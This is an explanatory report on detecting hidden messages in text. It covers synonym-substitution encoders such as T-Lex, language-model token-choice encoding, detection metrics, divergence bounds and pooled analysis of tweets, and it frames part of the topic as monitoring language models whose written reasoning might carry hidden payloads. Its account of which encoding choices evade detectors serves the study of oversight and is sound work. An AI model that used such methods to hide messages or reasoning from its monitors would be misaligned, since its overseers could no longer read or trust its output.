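# Detecting messages that machines hide in text: the evidence from two decades of steganalysis

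## What does it mean to detect a message hidden in text?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that outsiders do not suspect a message exists. Steganalysis is the study of how to detect such messages. Steganography dates back at least to ancient Greece. Herodotus describes a warning of Xerxes' invasion hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. Most modern research concerns digital images, in which a program can slightly change the values of many pixels without any visible effect. Text leaves less room for hidden messages because readers notice wrong words, and Wilson (2016), in *Hashing, Pooling and Coding*, found that research on text lagged well behind research on images. Language models have since reshaped the field. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, review 148 methods for hiding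 messages in language and 60 for detecting them.

The standard statement of the problem comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 imagined two prisoners in separate cells planning an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and would put both in solitary confinement if he found one in cipher. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Simmons had nuclear monitoring in mind. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) recount in *On The Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, the number of missiles without revealing their location. Each country's equipment might secretly send out more information than the other had agreed to. That work was classified at the time, and the story of the prisoners was a ruse to interest academics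 in it.

Researchers call a text without a hidden message a *cover text* and a text with one a *stego text*. The hidden message is the *payload*, measured in bits. Whoever hides it, whether a person, a program or a language model, is the *encoder*, and whoever can extract it is the *receiver*. The two usually share a secret *key*, a string of bits that they agree on in advance and use to hide and extract the payload. The *monitor*, like the warden, inspects texts and decides which are stego texts. The monitor can succeed without reading the payload, because the prisoners have lost once the warden knows that their letters carry hidden messages.

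Unlike steganography, encryption conceals a message's content but not its existence. Watermarking embeds a mark that lets someone later prove a text's origin or ownership. The mark's existence is often public, so an opponent tries to remove it rather than discover it. Encoders commonly encrypt the payload first, which makes it look like random bits, and then hide the result.

### What the monitor knows and may do

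Researchers usually assume that the monitor knows everything about the hiding method except the key. The assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Wilson applies this principle to published work, pointing out that if a scheme is safe only while nobody knows how it works, publishing it destroys its security. The principle doesn't address what the encoder knows about the monitor, which becomes important when the encoder is a language model that can reason about how people inspect its output.

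Kerckhoffs's principle alone rules out a large class of schemes, those that hide a payload in a text's formatting and leave the words unchanged. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet documents, had the government's word processors encode each user's identity in the spacing between words. Other schemes use font colours, lookalike letters from another alphabet, or zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which one invisible character stands for 0 and another for 1. Readers can't see these characters in the displayed text, but anyone who opens the file in a hexadecimal editor, which displays the raw bytes, will spot them at once.

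Wilson explains why such schemes fail so badly. How much an encoder can safely hide in a feature of a text depends on how unpredictably that feature varies in innocent texts, which information theorists call its entropy. Word spacing hardly varies within a document, and ordinary writers do not put invisible characters in the middle of English words, so the payload has almost no natural variation to blend into. A monitor who knows where to look can find it without statistics. Cleaning the text is easy too. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that tries to recognise machine-written text, a cleaning step removed zero-width characters that an attacker had inserted and restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because the step also standardised some characters in the originals. The rest of this report therefore leaves out formatting tricks.

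The literature calls a monitor passive if it only reads messages and active if it may also change them in transit. Wartime postal censors were active monitors who deleted lovers' X's from letters and rephrased telegrams. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. The equivalent measure against language models is paraphrase. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) notes that paraphrase can destroy a hidden message while preserving the apparent meaning of the text.

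An active monitor can rewrite every message that passes, so it does not have to detect anything. However, it also rewrites the innocent messages and learns nothing about who was hiding messages. Detection is the task of a passive monitor, which cannot edit the text. Wilson defines the monitor this way, as do Yan and colleagues.

### Changing a text and generating one

Methods that hide the payload in the language itself fall into two families. The older one modifies an existing text. Wilson's example is T-Lex, a program from 1999 that swaps words for synonyms. Given the sentence "he had a statuette on his mantlepiece", T-Lex finds one alternative for "statuette" ("figurine") and three for "mantlepiece" ("chimneypiece", "mantel" and "mantelpiece"). It numbers the words in each set alphabetically, including the original. A choice between two words encodes one bit and a choice among four encodes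 two, so "he had a figurine on his mantel" carries the payload 001, which a receiver with the same dictionary can recover. Other methods in this family reorder the parts of a sentence or paraphrase the whole sentence.

Modification has two weaknesses that matter to a monitor. It carries very little, because most words have no safe substitute. T-Lex hid about 0.14 bits per sentence, or one bit every seven sentences. And the substitutes often don't quite fit. T-Lex turned a tweet that began with "ta", the informal British word for thanks, into "tantalum for the lift to school". The encoder must also keep the original text away from the monitor, who could otherwise compare the two versions. For that reason, Wilson warns against taking covers from novels or news articles.

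The newer family uses a language model to generate a stego text without starting from a cover text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. Ordinarily, a program draws a token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. An encoder replaces the random draw with a choice that depends on the payload.

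Suppose a model had only three options for the next word after "The soup was". The table shows each word's probability and the bits that a Huffman code, a simple code that gives shorter strings to more likely words, would assign to it.

| Next word | Model's probability | Payload bits | Frequency in stego texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| cold | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| salty | 10% | 11 | 25% |

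The encoder writes "hot" if the next bit of the payload is 0 and "salty" if the next two bits are 11. A receiver who runs the same model on the same prompt gets the same list of candidates and can turn the words back into bits. A single word carries one or two bits, far more than T-Lex hides in a sentence.

All three sentences are good English, but the frequencies in the last column show a trace of the hidden message. Each bit of an encrypted payload is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so "hot" appears in 50% of stego texts, where the model alone would have produced it in 60%, and "salty" appears 2.5 times as often as it should. Better codes narrow the gap between the second column and the fourth, and some provably close it.

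### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector computes a score for a text and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. The score can come from a formula or from a neural network trained on many examples of text with and without hidden messages.

A monitor who knows how often each possible text occurs among covers and among stego texts can compute the best possible score. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses about where a text came from. By a theorem of Neyman and Pearson, the best score for this choice is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the text's probability among stego texts divided by its probability among covers. For any tolerated rate of one kind of mistake, a threshold on this score gives the lowest achievable rate of the other kind. In the soup example, with logarithms to base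 2, each "salty" adds log₂(0.25/0.10), or about 1.32, to the evidence for a hidden message, and each "hot" or "cold" subtracts about 0.26. One "salty" is weak evidence, but the sum climbs if the unlikely words keep turning up too often over a few hundred choices.

Detectors can mistakenly flag ordinary texts or miss stego texts, and a table of counts shows the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a monitor inspects 1,000 texts, 100 of which are stego texts.

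| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stego texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cover texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of stego texts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of cover texts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are stego texts, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The *base rate* is the share of stego texts among all texts inspected, here 10%.

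The false positive rate, 5% in this example, is easily confused with the chance that a flagged text is innocent, which is 36%. That chance also depends on the base rate, and it rises steeply when hidden messages are rare.

Many papers report *accuracy*, the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly. In the table, accuracy is 93.5%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90%. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend accuracy and precision for tests with about equal numbers of both kinds of text. Wilson uses the *equal prior error*, the average of the false positive rate and the share of stego texts missed. Here it is the average of 5% and 20%, or 12.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

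All these figures are measured at a single threshold. If the monitor lowers it, the detector catches more stego texts but also flags more cover texts. The *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen stego text scores higher than a randomly chosen cover text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives weight to thresholds that no monitor would use. Someone who intends to accuse people based on a flag cares about the far left of the curve, where false positives are very rare, and two detectors with the same AUC can differ a lot there.

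### The distance between cover and stego texts

Every error rate above describes a particular detector. To ask how well any detector could possibly do, one has to compare the two sources of text directly. Write C(x) for the probability of a text x among cover texts, the *cover distribution*, and S(x) for its probability among stego texts. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

D(C ‖ S) = Σ C(x) · log₂( C(x) / S(x) ),

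where the sum runs over all possible texts. In words, one takes each text, asks how much likelier it is as a cover than as a stego text, takes the logarithm, and averages the results according to how often innocent writers produce each text. The answer is in bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the single choice of a word about soup it is 0.6 × 0.263 + 0.3 × 0.263 − 0.1 × 1.322, or about 0.105 bits.

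Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) write in *Information Forensics and Security* that the divergence bounds the performance of the best detector a monitor can build. Cachin proved a simple version: a monitor that never flags a cover text must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the stego texts, where D is the divergence in bits. For the single word about soup, D is 0.105, so the monitor must miss at least 93% of them. Over 100 independent choices of the same kind, the divergences add up to about 10.5 bits, and the bound falls below one in a thousand. The bound then allows for a detector that misses so few, but does not show that any actual detector does so well. If the divergence is zero, the monitor can do no better than guess, however much text it reads.

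The weak point of the definition is C, the cover distribution. The soup example assumed one, but nobody has such a table for real language. Cachin acknowledges the problem. By the definition, a string of encrypted bits is a perfect stego text wherever the covers are themselves random bits, yet "no warden would allow the prisoners" to exchange such strings. Yan and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that reproduce a language model's distribution exactly. The resulting text is indistinguishable from the model's ordinary output, which doesn't help an encoder whose monitor expects letters written by a person.

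Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the difficulty is worse when the monitor inspects a language model's written reasoning. To estimate the cover distribution, the monitor would need a collection of reasoning texts known to hide nothing, but to assemble one it would already need to be able to tell which texts hide something. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models and training procedures that a collection from one model may not work for another.

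## Can a detector tell when words have been swapped for synonyms?

A monitor can look for swapped synonyms by using two patterns in ordinary writing, namely which word people prefer when several mean the same thing and which other words usually surround it. An encoder that chooses synonyms to fit a hidden message will sooner or later break one of these patterns. Checking them requires much less information than the probability of every message an innocent person might write, which nobody can list. Researchers have built detectors on both patterns since 2006, and most have tested them on an encoder called T-Lex.

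### How T-Lex picks its words

Winstein published T-Lex in *Lexical Steganography* (1998) as an encoder, a decoder and a data file of synonyms. In *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems* (2006), Taskiran, Topkara and colleagues use a sentence calling San Jose an excellent little city to show how T-Lex turns several word choices into a single number. The dictionary offers four substitutes for "excellent" ("decent", "fine", "great" and "wonderful"), numbered 0 to 3, and two for "city" ("metropolis" and "town"), numbered 0 and 1.

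Suppose the payload is 101, which is binary for 5. T-Lex writes 5 as 2a + b, where a and b are the numbers assigned to the first and second substitutes. Only a = 2 and b = 1 fit, so San Jose becomes "a great little town". This example numbers only the substitutes, whereas T-Lex also numbers the original words.

The synonyms come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning. Many words belong to more than one set. "Marry" is in one set with "wed" and "espouse" and in another with "wed", "tie" and "splice", so a receiver who saw "marry" in a message would not know which set to use. Winstein solved this by keeping only words that always appear in the same sets, such as "marry" and "wed", as Chang and Clark explain in *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution* (2014). About 30% of WordNet's single words meet this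 rule, in sets of 2.56 words on average.

The rule guarantees that the receiver can read the payload, but a substituted word may not suit its sentence. When Taskiran and colleagues hid a short message in *Pride and Prejudice*, "soon afterwards dispatched" became "soon subsequently dispatched", and "say nothing of the bad" became "say nada of the bad". "Soon subsequently" is poor English in any book, while "nada" might pass in a modern text message but not in Austen. A program has to find such phrases by their improbability, but innocent text also contains many improbable phrases.

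### The first detector and its false alarms

Taskiran and colleagues built what they believed was the first detector for text of this kind. They trained trigram models on 30,000 of 40,000 sentences from Reuters news reports. A trigram model counts three-word sequences in its training text to estimate how likely each word is to follow the two before it. They trained eight versions, one for each combination of three settings: whether the vocabulary was open or closed, whether the model could skip over words, and whether it counted sequences that occurred only once.

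Each model produced eleven measurements of a sentence, such as its total probability, the probability of its least likely word and the number of words missing from the model's vocabulary. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, then combined the measurements to classify the sentence as altered or unaltered.

For the test, T-Lex hid a 781-bit message in the remaining 10,000 sentences, changing 1,169 of them. The support vector machine was trained on 500 changed and 500 unchanged sentences, which left 669 changed and 8,331 unchanged sentences to classify. It flagged 84.9% of the changed sentences, which the paper's abstract reports as its accuracy. But it correctly passed only 38.6% of the unchanged sentences, a false positive rate of 61.4%. It therefore flagged about 568 changed sentences and about 5,115 unchanged ones.

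| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stego sentences | 568 | 101 | 669 |
| Unmodified sentences | 5,115 | 3,216 | 8,331 |
| Total | 5,683 | 3,317 | 9,000 |

Of the 5,683 sentences the detector flagged, 568 (10%) were stego sentences. Since 7.4% of all the test sentences were stego sentences, a flagged sentence was only slightly more likely than average to be one. The detector classified 42% of all sentences correctly, while a program that flagged nothing would have classified 93% correctly. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (Nechta and Fionov, 2011) mistakenly gives 38.6% as the detector's false positive rate, when it is the share of unmodified sentences that the detector classified correctly.

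One of the paper's examples helps explain the false alarms. A footballer scores "in the 80th minute, four transactions after coming on". T-Lex had evidently replaced "minutes" with "transactions", because both words can mean the record of a meeting. The trigram model gave "transactions" a probability of about four in a million, but the probabilities of some unchanged words were lower still: about one in two million for "80th" and zero for the footballer's name. News reports are full of names and numbers, so a detector that looks for unlikely words will find them almost everywhere. Taskiran and colleagues pointed out that newswire is among the hardest material for this reason. They also expected much better results from judging several sentences of a text together, as nearly all later detectors did.

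### Words that do not fit their context

A rare word can still suit its context, so later detectors measured how well each word fits its neighbours. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Steganalysis of synonym-substitution based natural language watermarking*, measured this fit using Google instead of a fixed collection of text. They gave rare words more weight than common ones, since a word like "the" fits beside almost any other. A support vector machine then classified each article from its sequence of suitability scores, and was correct for 90.0% of articles. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2011), in *Steganalysis against substitution-based linguistic steganography based on context clusters*, similarly scored each synonym together with the words around it as a cluster.

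The increase from 42% to 90% comes partly from the better measure and partly from judging whole articles instead of single sentences. An article contains many swapped words, while a sentence may contain only one or none.

Encoders can run the same kind of check before they send a message. Taskiran and colleagues foresaw this in 2006 but thought it would take too much computation. *Hiding information by context-based synonym substitution* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2009) presented an encoder that accepts a synonym only if it suits the context, so the candidates for a word change from one sentence to the next.

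Chang and Clark built the most carefully documented version. Their encoder consults a Google collection of word sequences from over a trillion words of web text. For a candidate word w, it adds up how often the sequences of two, three, four and five words around the gap occur with w in place, and combines the totals:

Count(w) = log f₂ + log f₃ + log f₄ + log f₅,

where fₙ is the total for sequences of n words and the logarithm of zero counts as zero. Dividing by the highest count among the candidates gives a score between 0 and 1. Take "clever" as a replacement for "bright" in "he was bright and independent and proud". The totals are 302,492 for two words, 8,072 for three, 343 for four and none for five, which gives a count of 27.5. If the best candidate reaches 30, "clever" scores 0.92 and passes a threshold of 0.9.

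Thirty native speakers rated the results on a scale from 1 (poor English) to 4 (perfect English). The 60 test sentences came from a BBC journalist's blog, and each had about two changes. The originals averaged 3.67, the sentences with checked synonyms 3.33, and those with random synonyms 2.82. The check therefore removed a little more than half of the drop in rating, but readers still rated the checked sentences lower than the originals.

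One problem is that short, common word sequences dominate the score. In Chang and Clark's example, "even" scores 0.74 as a substitute for "eve" in "on the eve of the wedding" because "the even" and "even of" are both frequent on the web. Their published sample of stego text, produced with a threshold of 0.9, contains the clause "they cost of wider interest to our readers", where "cost of" is a common word pair. A stricter threshold rejects more of these mistakes but also many good synonyms, which leaves fewer words to carry the payload. In Wilson's CoverTweet, an encoder for tweets, a person makes the final choice instead.

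It is less clear whether a detector would catch the checked text. Chang and Clark ran their encoder on 1,000 texts from the British National Corpus, replacing 152,268 words, and compared the numbers of high- and low-frequency words before and after. The numbers were very close, apart from a slight rise in low-frequency words. But they counted how often each word appeared within its own text, not how common it was compared with its synonyms, and they did not train a detector on the two sets of texts. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the encoder was safe from detection.

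### Words that are too rare among their synonyms

Counting how often a text uses each word in a set of synonyms exposes T-Lex even when every substitute makes sense. Writers strongly prefer some synonyms to others, but the random bits being hidden determine which one T-Lex uses. Suppose writers use one of two interchangeable words 90% of the time. If each word encodes one bit, T-Lex will use each of them half the time.

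A second detector that Chen's group published in 2011 measures this directly. According to *A Word-Embedding-Based Steganalysis Method for Linguistic Steganography via Synonym Substitution* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2018), the detector looks up the relative frequency of each synonym within its set, then takes the mean and variance over the whole text. In the example, the more common word has a relative frequency of 0.9 and the rarer one 0.1. The mean is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, for a text with no hidden message, and 0.5 for a text in which every synonym carries payload.

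Swaps are harder to detect when the *embedding rate*, the share of a text's synonyms that carry payload, is low. In the same example, at a rate of 25%, three quarters of the synonyms still follow the writer's habits, and the average falls by only 0.08, to 0.74. In a text with 100 synonyms, chance alone moves an innocent average by about 0.024, so the drop stands out. With ten synonyms, chance moves it by about 0.076, and the drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of synonyms, detecting a quarter of the embedding rate with the same confidence takes about sixteen times as many synonyms.

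In 2014 Lingyun Xiang's group published a variant that sorts the words in each synonym set from most to least frequent. It describes every synonym in a text by a pair of numbers, its rank and the size of its set. Substitution makes pairs for the more frequent words scarcer and pairs for the less frequent words more common, and the detector looks for that shift.

Both methods require the synonym dictionary, because the monitor can't calculate a word's rank or relative frequency without knowing its synonyms. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the monitor is assumed to have this knowledge, and anyone can download T-Lex with its data file. A monitor facing an unknown encoder would have to guess the synonym sets.

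Designers of encoders responded by keeping word frequencies unchanged. *Synonym Substitution Steganalysis Based on Heterogeneous Feature Extraction and Hard Sample Mining* (Wang, Du and Liu, 2025) describes a code from 2019 that groups the synonyms in a text and hides the message in the positions of the rarer words. If a group of four contains one rare word and three common ones, the encoder can put the rare word in any of the four places and so convey two bits. The number of rare words stays the same, so a detector that only counts them cannot detect the message.

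Another response to detectors was to change fewer words. *Matrix coding*, a technique from image steganography, hides any four bits across 15 synonyms by changing at most one of them. One time in 16, the text already encodes the right bits and needs no change. The payload is only about a quarter of a bit per synonym, but the encoder changes just one synonym in 16 on average.

### Detectors that combine fit and frequency

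Preserving one property of a text tends to disturb another. If an encoder moves a rare synonym to a place where the writer chose the common one, the word counts stay the same, but the rare word probably fits the surrounding words less well. Recent detectors exploit this by learning much more about context than early ones could.

Xiang, Yu and colleagues used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text so that words with similar surroundings get similar lists. For each word that has synonyms, their detector measures how closely its list matches those of the words around it, giving more weight to informative neighbours, and then does the same for every other word in the synonym set. In Coleridge's line "He holds him with his glittering eye", "glittering" fits better than "aglitter", "glinting" and "glittery". Choosing by frequency alone would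 have favoured "glittery", which returned more Google results than "glittering". The detector judges a text by how often the word used is the best fit in its set, how far it falls short when it is not, and how good the fit is on average.

Xiang's group next used a neural network to select the measurements. In *A convolutional neural network-based linguistic steganalysis for synonym substitution steganography*, Xiang, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained a network that slides windows of three to five words along a sentence and learns which patterns indicate a substitution. A second network uses the scores of all the sentences to classify the text as a whole.

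The network classified 82.25% of single sentences correctly. It caught 79.5% of the stego sentences with a precision of 73.2%. On a test set of 1,605,752 cover sentences and 893,220 stego sentences, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 16%, a large improvement on 61.4%. The precision is high largely because 36% of the test sentences were stego sentences. With the mix that Taskiran and colleagues used, the same error rates would give a precision of about 28%. Even this comparison favors the network somewhat, because its sentences came from Project Gutenberg books, which contain fewer names and figures than news reports.

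Judging whole texts works far better. Xiang, Guo and colleagues compared four generations of detectors on 5,000 Gutenberg texts and their T-Lex versions. The table shows the accuracy of each at four embedding rates.

| Detector | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym ranks (2014) | 68.4% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Relative frequency (2011) | 81.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Word embeddings (2018) | 90.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
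| Convolutional networks (2019) | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

When every synonym in a text carries hidden data, the choice of detector hardly matters, and even counting relative frequencies classifies 99% of texts correctly. The newer methods are more accurate than counting when only 25% of the synonyms carry data and the rest are the writer's own.

The texts were also long. The researchers extracted almost 5.5 million sentences with synonyms from 25,000 texts, or about 220 per text. An escape plan hidden in a short letter would give a monitor far fewer of these sentences to examine.

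The embedding detector had a further advantage in that its training data included the original wording. The version in the table learned its word embeddings from the same Gutenberg collection that supplied the cover texts. The effect seems to have been small, since a version that learned from Google News did almost as well, with 90.2% at the lowest rate.

The two-stage detector of Wang and colleagues does not need a synonym dictionary, because it learns from pairs of original and altered texts which words tend to be substitutes. The monitor still needs an encoder, or something like it, to produce the altered texts. The first stage looks in each sentence for words that clash with their neighbours and relates them to the rest of the sentence. It then passes on the probabilities that the sentence is a stego sentence or a cover sentence, along with a detailed numerical description of it. The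 convolutional detector of 2019 passed on only the two probabilities. The second stage processes all the descriptions together and focuses especially on sentences that the first stage could not classify confidently.

Wang and colleagues tested the context-based detector on film reviews, news and tweets, which they joined into messages of 50 sentences. It classified 96.5% of messages correctly when T-Lex used a quarter of the synonyms. The code that preserves word frequencies escapes the counting detectors it was designed to escape, but the context-based detector classified 99.6% of messages correctly against it, and 99.7% after training only on T-Lex.

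Matrix coding was harder to detect. Detection accuracy fell to 94.3% when the encoder hid four bits in every 15 synonyms, and to 81.7% when the detector had been trained on T-Lex without any examples of matrix coding. Making fewer changes evidently hid the message better than making changes that preserved the text's statistics.

None of these tests included the context-checked encoder of Chang and Clark. The nearest equivalent is an encoder from 2017 that gives every possible substitution a penalty, based on how much it would disturb both the word statistics and the meaning, and then searches for the way to encode the payload with the lowest total penalty. Xiang, Yu and colleagues tested it and still obtained an F-value above 90%. The F-value is an average of precision and the true positive rate that drops sharply if either is low. So taking moderate account of context did not hide the payload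 from a detector that modelled context better than the encoder did. These experiments could not show what happens when the encoder has the better language model, because none of the encoders had one.

### Short messages and unfamiliar writing

By 2025, a detector could tell that words in a text had been swapped for synonyms if the text was long, the program that made the swaps was known, a fair number of words had been changed, and the detector had been trained on similar writing. Results get worse when any of these conditions is not met.

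Even the best detector is less accurate on short texts. When Wang and colleagues joined tweets into messages of 50 sentences, their detector classified 97.4% of them correctly, compared with 84.5% of tweets in their original form. Its accuracy stayed above 95% on film reviews and news articles in their original form, which are much longer than tweets. The convolutional network's 82% accuracy suggests that a single sentence from a book is harder still, and no detector of synonym substitution has come close to classifying single sentences reliably.

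The source of the innocent text matters about as much. A detector learns what normal writing looks like from its training examples, and what is normal in a tweet may be odd in a news report. Wang and colleagues trained their detector on one of the three sources and tested it on another. Average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 97.0% when the training and test texts came from the same mixture of sources and encoders. Accuracy was lowest, at 79.2%, when the detector was trained on tweets and tested on news. When both the source and the encoder were new, the average fell to 82.7%. A monitor reading messages from strangers should expect these lower figures, because it won't have examples of each stranger's innocent writing in advance.

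Another reason for caution is that detectors have been tested on few systems. Xiang, Guo and colleagues note that T-Lex was the only complete system of its kind available online, and that detectors had mainly attacked T-Lex or one of its variants. The gains in accuracy over two decades were therefore mostly measured against a program from 1998 and a few variants of it. Wang and colleagues concede that their detector may struggle with encoders that adapt.

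These papers also leave open how many innocent people a monitor would accuse. The first experiment, in 2006, reported its errors on unmodified sentences, but most later papers give accuracy, precision or F-values on test sets with a large share of stego texts. A detector with 97% accuracy on equal numbers of cover and stego texts could have a false positive rate anywhere from zero to 6%.

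## Does it help to judge many texts from one sender together?

A short text such as a tweet has little room for a payload, so anyone who hides a long message in such texts has to send many of them. Each text gives a detector little to measure, but a monitor who collects them can analyze them together. Researchers call this *pooled steganalysis*. Its aim is to identify senders who hide messages, even if the monitor cannot tell which of their texts carry a payload.

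Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, introduced the idea for images. In Ker's example, police search the computer of a suspect who has many pictures. If they test each picture separately, even a good detector will flag some innocent ones, so a few flags don't prove that the suspect hid anything. A single picture rarely holds enough evidence for a false positive rate as low as one in 100,000, but many pictures together might.

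The encoder's best strategy depends on how the monitor combines the scores. If the monitor counts how many pictures score above zero, a very high score counts no more than a slightly positive one, so the encoder should fill a few pictures completely. If the monitor averages the scores, how the encoder spreads the payload makes no difference.

Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015), in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, were the first to pool evidence successfully in any medium. Their target was CoverTweet, an encoder they had built and human readers had failed to detect.

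### CoverTweet and its human judges

CoverTweet rewords a tweet until the wording carries the payload. It takes its substitutions from the Paraphrase Database, a collection of more than 100 million rules that a program extracted from translated texts. If "carpet" in one sentence and "rug" in another both correspond to the French "tapis", the database lists them as paraphrases.

A keyed hash function assigns each possible rewording a short string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. If the payload is four bits long, about one rewording in 16 has a string that matches it. CoverTweet keeps the matches and ranks them using the reliability of the rewording rules and a language model trained on about 75 million tweets. A person then picks one that reads well. For "I don't like my hair cut", 3,688 rewordings matched the payload. Some of the top 20 contained nonsense such as "doing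 n't like", but "I don't really like my hair cut" was also available.

Wilson tested the result on 20 human judges. For each Twitter user, a judge first read tweets known to contain no hidden data, then saw 20 more and had to pick out the ten that carried four hidden bits each. The judges found 515 of the 1,000 tweets with hidden data, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.18), and they did no better when they felt confident. Some mistook a user's own inconsistency, such as writing both "you" and "u" in the same tweet, for a sign of tampering.

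The judges knew roughly how CoverTweet worked but did not have its paraphrase rules. Wilson chose the wording of every stego tweet, so the test reflects one careful person's judgement.

### What the detector measures

The automated detector had access to the rules and took 203 measurements of each tweet, grouped into four classes. The table shows how well each class worked alone on batches of ten tweets. The tweets came from an automatic version of CoverTweet, which sends the top-ranked wording without asking a person. The error rate is the equal prior error, which is 50% for guessing.

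| Class | Examples | Measurements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic counts | Number of words, word length, uses of "the" or "just" | 131 | 34.5% |
| Word sequences | Probability of the tweet under a language model | 15 | 31.1% |
| Word lengths | Probability of its sequence of long and short words | 30 | 37.6% |
| Paraphrase rules | Share of words with substitutes, probability of the likeliest rewording | 27 | 21.7% |
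| All four | | 203 | 16.9% |

The paraphrase rules were the most useful because they work in both directions. When the monitor applies CoverTweet's substitutions to a stego tweet, the resulting rewordings always include the original. The monitor does not know which one that is, but it can check whether any rewording is more probable than the tweet that was sent. Wilson found no rewording more probable than the tweet itself for 63% of cover tweets, compared with 8% of stego tweets.

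Adding the paraphrase measurements to the basic counts and word sequences cut the error rate from 26.6% to 18.0%. Even inexact rules can help the monitor. CoverTweet's rules slightly improved detection of T-Lex, although T-Lex's own dictionary helped much more.

To judge a batch, the detector calculates the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each measurement across the texts, which turns 203 measurements into 812. The mean reveals small changes that always go in the same direction, such as a slight drop in probability. The variance reveals changes that make a sender's writing less consistent. The minimum and maximum can reveal a single bizarre substitution that an average would hide. The automatic version produced several such substitutions, including "rues" for "streets" and "gout" for "drop".

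### From single tweets to batches

Wilson and colleagues had data for 1,000 Twitter users, with 1,000 automatically produced stego tweets each. They trained the detector on half the users and tested it on the other half, so it had no earlier examples of a test user's writing. For the human-filtered version, they had only ten users, with 100 stego tweets each at every payload size.

The detector barely beat guessing on single tweets. With one bit per tweet, the AUC was 0.551 for automatic tweets and 0.509 for human-filtered ones, where 0.5 is guessing. This is partly because about half of all tweets already have the right bit, and CoverTweet leaves those unchanged, so even a detector that recognised every altered tweet could reach an AUC of only about 0.75.

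In batches of 100, the AUC for automatic tweets rose to 0.963. Wilson reports that in the same experiment, the error rate fell from 43% for single tweets to 9% for batches of 100, and detection became almost perfect with batches of 1,000. The test was too small to show whether pooling achieves the very low false positive rates that Ker hoped for. Five hundred users with 1,000 tweets each yield only 5,000 innocent batches of 100, too few to measure a rate of one in 100,000.

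Human-filtered tweets were harder to detect, but pooling helped detect them too. With four bits per tweet and batches of 100, the error rate was 21%, although human judges had been unable to distinguish such tweets from genuine ones. This figure is imprecise because the ten users provided only ten stego and ten cover batches of that size, and with 20 batches, chance alone can easily move an error rate by nine percentage points. At one bit per tweet, human-filtered tweets stayed close to undetectable until the batches reached 100 tweets, when the error rate fell to between 33% and 39%.

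The tweets a sender leaves out can also be evidence. When the person working with CoverTweet finds no acceptable wording with the right bits, the simplest solution is to discard the tweet, which happened to 53% of tweets at four bits. The discarded tweets tend to have few possible rewordings, so the sender's feed contains too few tweets of this kind. The 21% figure comes from a test that removed such tweets from both the innocent batches and the batches with hidden messages. When Wilson left them in the innocent batches only, as a monitor would find them, the error rate fell to 5%. It was 25% if the encoder could somehow send the unusable tweets as padding.

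### The square root law

Pooling limits how much an encoder can hide over time. Suppose a sender posts n texts, and hiding the payload shifts the frequency of some feature by an amount g in each of them. The KL divergence between an altered text and an innocent one is zero when g is zero, and positive when g is slightly above or below zero. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point and rises with the square of the distance from it. For small g, the divergence per text is therefore about c · g², where c is a constant that depends on the feature. Divergences of independent texts add up, which gives

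total divergence ≈ n · c · g².

The payload grows roughly in proportion to n · g. To keep the total divergence at a fixed level D, the sender has to reduce g to √(D / (c · n)) as n grows. The payload is then proportional to √(n · D / c), so it grows only with the square root of n, a result called the *square root law*. A sender who posts four times as many texts can hide only twice as much in total without raising the divergence, so each text carries half as much.

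Suppose that 20% of innocent tweets contain an unusual wording, and that hiding a bit in a tweet raises the chance to 30%. Among 100 innocent tweets, the monitor expects 20 with unusual wordings, and the count typically varies by about four (the standard deviation). The table shows how far a sender's expected count rises above an innocent sender's.

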